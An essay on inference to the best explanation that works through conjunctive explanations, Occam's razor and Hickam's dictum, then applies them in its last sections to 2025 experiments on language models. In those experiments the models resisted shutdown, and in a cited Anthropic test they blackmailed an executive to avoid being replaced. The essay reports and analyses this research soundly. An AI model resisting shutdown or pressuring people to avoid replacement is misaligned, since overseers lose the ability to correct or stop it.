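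Loveliness may not be a reliable guide to which explanation is true. It can't be one between nested explanations, because "A and B" is never more probable than A, however much more understanding it gives. The experiments on the conjunction fallacy are another reason for caution. *Jonah Schupbach and David Glass, Conjunctive Explanations*, a book review, raises a more basic difficulty. Probabilities are supposed to reflect everything that bears on whether a hypothesis is true. If they already include a virtue such as unification, it shouldn't count again, and if they don't, it is unclear why it should count as evidence at all.

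Lipton's most practical advice is to ask *contrastive* questions, which have the form "Why this rather than that?" Untreated syphilis can cause paresis, a partial paralysis. If Smith has paresis and Jones, who never had syphilis, does not, Smith's syphilis may explain the difference. But it can't explain why Smith has paresis and Doe does not if Doe also had untreated syphilis, because a cause present in both cases did not make the difference between them.

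### Explanations that compete but can both be true

Wesley Salmon objected to the idea of a single best explanation because two explanations are sometimes better than one. Lipton answered that people need to choose only between explanations that compete. If two are compatible, they may accept both.

Schupbach (2019) argues in *Conjunctive Explanations and Inference to the Best Explanation* that this reply would exclude Lipton's own favourite example. In the 1840s, Ignaz Semmelweis investigated why childbed fever killed about three times as many women in one maternity ward of a Viennese hospital as in the other. He considered women's position during birth, fear caused by a priest who often passed through, and infection from the hands of students who had come from autopsies. All three explanations could have been true at once, but Semmelweis treated them as rivals and inferred that the students'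 hands were to blame.

Schupbach and David Glass count two explanations as competing if, given the evidence, the other would be less probable if one were true. Explaining away is a common reason for this. Semmelweis's explanations compete in this sense because any one of them might account for the deaths by itself.

Even so, two competing explanations can be best together. Schupbach imagines two burglars, Moriarty and Smith, who are sworn enemies and would hardly ever work together. Moriarty always leaves a pendant marked "M", and Smith always floods the house. A victim comes home to a flood and a pendant. Suppose this leaves a detective with the following probabilities:

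| | Smith took part | Smith did not |
|---|---|---|
| **Moriarty took part** | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| **Moriarty did not** | 0.28 | 0.04 |

Each man has a 0.68 probability of having taken part. If the detective learned that Smith was there, the probability for Moriarty would fall to 0.59, so the two explanations compete. But "both" is still more probable than any other complete explanation, and a rule that forced the detective to pick one man would lead him away from it. (He shouldn't announce that both did it, either, because the probability is only 0.40.)

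Schupbach proposes adding combinations of the original hypotheses, such as "both" or "at least one of them", to the list of explanations. I think this is right, but it brings back the problem of nested explanations. "At least one" has a probability of 0.96 here and will always rank above "both" if the detective ranks the list by probability. The detective has to decide how much detail he needs and then compare explanations at that level of detail.

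Henderson (2022), in *On the mutual exclusivity of competing hypotheses*, proposes comparing general theories with one another at a higher level and specific hypotheses at a lower one. In the example with four causes, the engineer might first compare whether the failure had one cause or two, and two is more probable, at 0.65. The engineer would then compare the possible pairs at the lower level. Given two causes, "A with B" has a probability of 0.51 and "A with D" has 0.49, so the engineer can be fairly confident that there were two causes while knowing almost nothing about whether B or D accompanied A.

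### Does the simpler explanation deserve to win?

*Occam's razor* is the principle that people should prefer simpler explanations. In medicine, it means looking for one disease that accounts for all of a patient's symptoms. MDedge's *As Populations Age, Occam’s Razor Loses Its Diagnostic Edge* adds the usual condition that the single disease must explain the facts as well as several diseases would.

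Doctors also have an opposing principle, *Hickam's dictum*: "a patient can have as many diseases as he damn well pleases" (Aberegg, Poole and Locke, 2024, *Hickam's Dictum*). *Diagnostic Parsimony* gives the example of Saint's triad, a combination of hiatal hernia, gallbladder disease and diverticulosis (small pouches in the wall of the bowel). The three conditions share no known mechanism, but some patients have them all.

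We can use probability to decide which principle to follow in a given case. Suppose a patient has two symptoms. A rare disease that affects 1 person in 10,000 always causes both. One common disease always causes the first symptom, and another, independent of it, always causes the second. In young adults, each common disease affects 1 person in 200, so 1 in 40,000 has both, and the single rare disease is four times as probable as the pair. In old people, each common disease affects 1 in 10, so 1 in 100 has both, and the pair is a hundred times as probable as the rare disease. A doctor who always followed Occam's razor and diagnosed the single disease would usually be right about the young patients with both symptoms but wrong about the old ones.

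When little else is known, it is reasonable to lean towards the simpler explanation, for two reasons. Adding a cause to an explanation lowers its probability unless the causes already in it make the new one certain. Complicated explanations also tend to fit many possible outcomes, so they give each one less probability. If a single fault would produce the observed pattern of errors with probability 0.9, while a mixture of faults was equally likely to produce any of ten patterns, the observed pattern favours the single fault by nine to one.

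The first objection to favoring the simpler explanation concerns the meaning of "simple". Lipton notes that philosophers have no agreed analysis of simplicity, and that some suspect the same explanation could be simple in one wording and complex in another.

The conjunction rule doesn't support the razor either, although it can appear to. Under the rule, "the filter changed" is at least as probable as "the filter and the instructions changed", but only because the first claim leaves room for other changes. The same isn't true of "*only* the filter changed". If staff rewrite the instructions four times out of five when they retrain the filter, then before any other evidence, it is four times as probable that both changed as that only the filter did.

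### Why did models resist shutdown?

In 2025, researchers disagreed about why some language models had interfered with their own shutdown in tests. One explanation was a drive to persist, and the other was unclear instructions about what mattered most.

The tests came from Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) describes the fullest version, by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues. They gave thirteen models a series of maths problems. Partway through, each model learned that asking for the next problem would shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

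Telling the models to comply with a shutdown reduced resistance to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Specifying that this applied even if they could not finish the task reduced Grok 4's resistance to 67%, and giving shutdown priority over everything else reduced it to 2%.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind built a similar test for their analysis, *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*. They ran each version 1,000 times with Gemini 2.5 Pro:

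| Version of the test | Runs in which the model complied |
|---|---|
| Shutdown notice during the task | 7% |
| Same, with an earlier instruction to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Same, with shutdown given priority and an explanation of how to comply | 100% |
| Same, with a warning that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Shutdown notice after the task, with the original instructions | 100% |

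Under the last three versions, o3 and o4-mini also complied in all of their 500 runs.

The 7% exaggerates how often Gemini resisted. Rajamanoharan and Nanda counted a run as compliant only if the model immediately asked for the next problem, so a model that looked at a file before complying would have failed. Sometimes the model stopped, apparently because it thought that was how to accept a shutdown. The clarified version both corrected this misunderstanding and set the priority, so the rise from 84% to 100% doesn't show how much each change contributed.

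Rajamanoharan and Nanda's analysis doesn't contradict Palisade's results. They did not test Grok 4, the model that resisted most after the first clarifications. They also tried Palisade's clarified instructions in their own test and found them less effective than the instructions they had written. And zero failures in 1,000 runs is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%.

### Could both explanations hold?

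"A drive to persist" can mean two things. A model might value survival for its own sake, or it might avoid shutdown only because shutdown would stop it finishing its task. The second kind is compatible with the DeepMind explanation and almost part of it, because unclear instructions would not lead a model to interfere with a shutdown unless something, such as the task, gave it a reason to keep going.

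In the comments on the DeepMind analysis, a critic argued that the important lesson was that avoiding shutdown helps with almost any goal, so a model that works this out will tend to avoid shutdown. Clear instructions may outweigh that reasoning without removing it, and nobody can write an instruction against every harmful shortcut. A co-author of the analysis replied that a goal a user sets in a prompt is much less worrying than one a model carries from task to task, because the user can also set limits on it. A Palisade researcher later said that the group had never claimed to find a general survival drive, and agreed with Nanda that much of the resistance came from something like a drive to finish the task.

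The remaining question is whether the models also valued survival for its own sake. An illustration with invented figures shows how far the experiments can settle it. Take "the results" to be resistance under the original instructions and full compliance in the last three versions of the test:

| Explanation | Prior | Probability of the results | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear priority, no survival drive | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.57 |
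| Unclear priority and a weak survival drive | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.42 |
| A survival drive strong enough to override clear instructions | 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

The results almost eliminate the strong drive. The odds between the first two explanations remain 4 to 3, because a drive too weak to override clear instructions would produce the same behaviour as no drive. The probability of some survival drive therefore falls from 0.60 to 0.43. Similarly, Rajamanoharan and Nanda lowered their probability for self-preservation but did not rule it out, because they thought the test was too sensitive to wording to detect a mild preference.

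Lipton's contrastive questions help here too. Gemini complied under the clarified instructions and not under the original ones, and because the model was the same, the instructions made the difference. Grok 4 resisted in 72% of runs, while GPT-5, given the same instruction, resisted in none, so that difference must lie in the models. It needn't be a survival drive, since one model may have a stronger tendency to finish its task or to suspect a trick. In 89% of the runs in which Gemini failed to comply despite being told to allow shutdown, it expressed uncertainty about whether the notice was part of the real puzzle.

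Models' behavior in other tests may have different causes. A reader of the DeepMind analysis pointed to an Anthropic experiment in which models learned from a fictional company's emails that an executive planned to replace them. Most models blackmailed him even when they had no explicit goal and the emails said their replacement would have the same priorities. Ambiguity about whether a task or a shutdown takes priority can't explain that, because there was no task. Anthropic suspected a mixture of a desire for self-preservation, bad reasoning and suspicion of the set-up.

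Someone who writes instructions for an AI agent should start with unclear priority, which is the most probable single cause and is easy to fix. Judging whether instructions are a sufficient safeguard requires the probability that a model has *any* motive strong enough to override them in the situations that matter. Thorstad points out that the maths test involved no serious harm and that most of the resistance to clarified instructions came from one model, so he doubts that the test shows much about shutdown in a catastrophe. These limits are also a reason not to treat full compliance in the test as evidence that a shutdown would work in a catastrophe.
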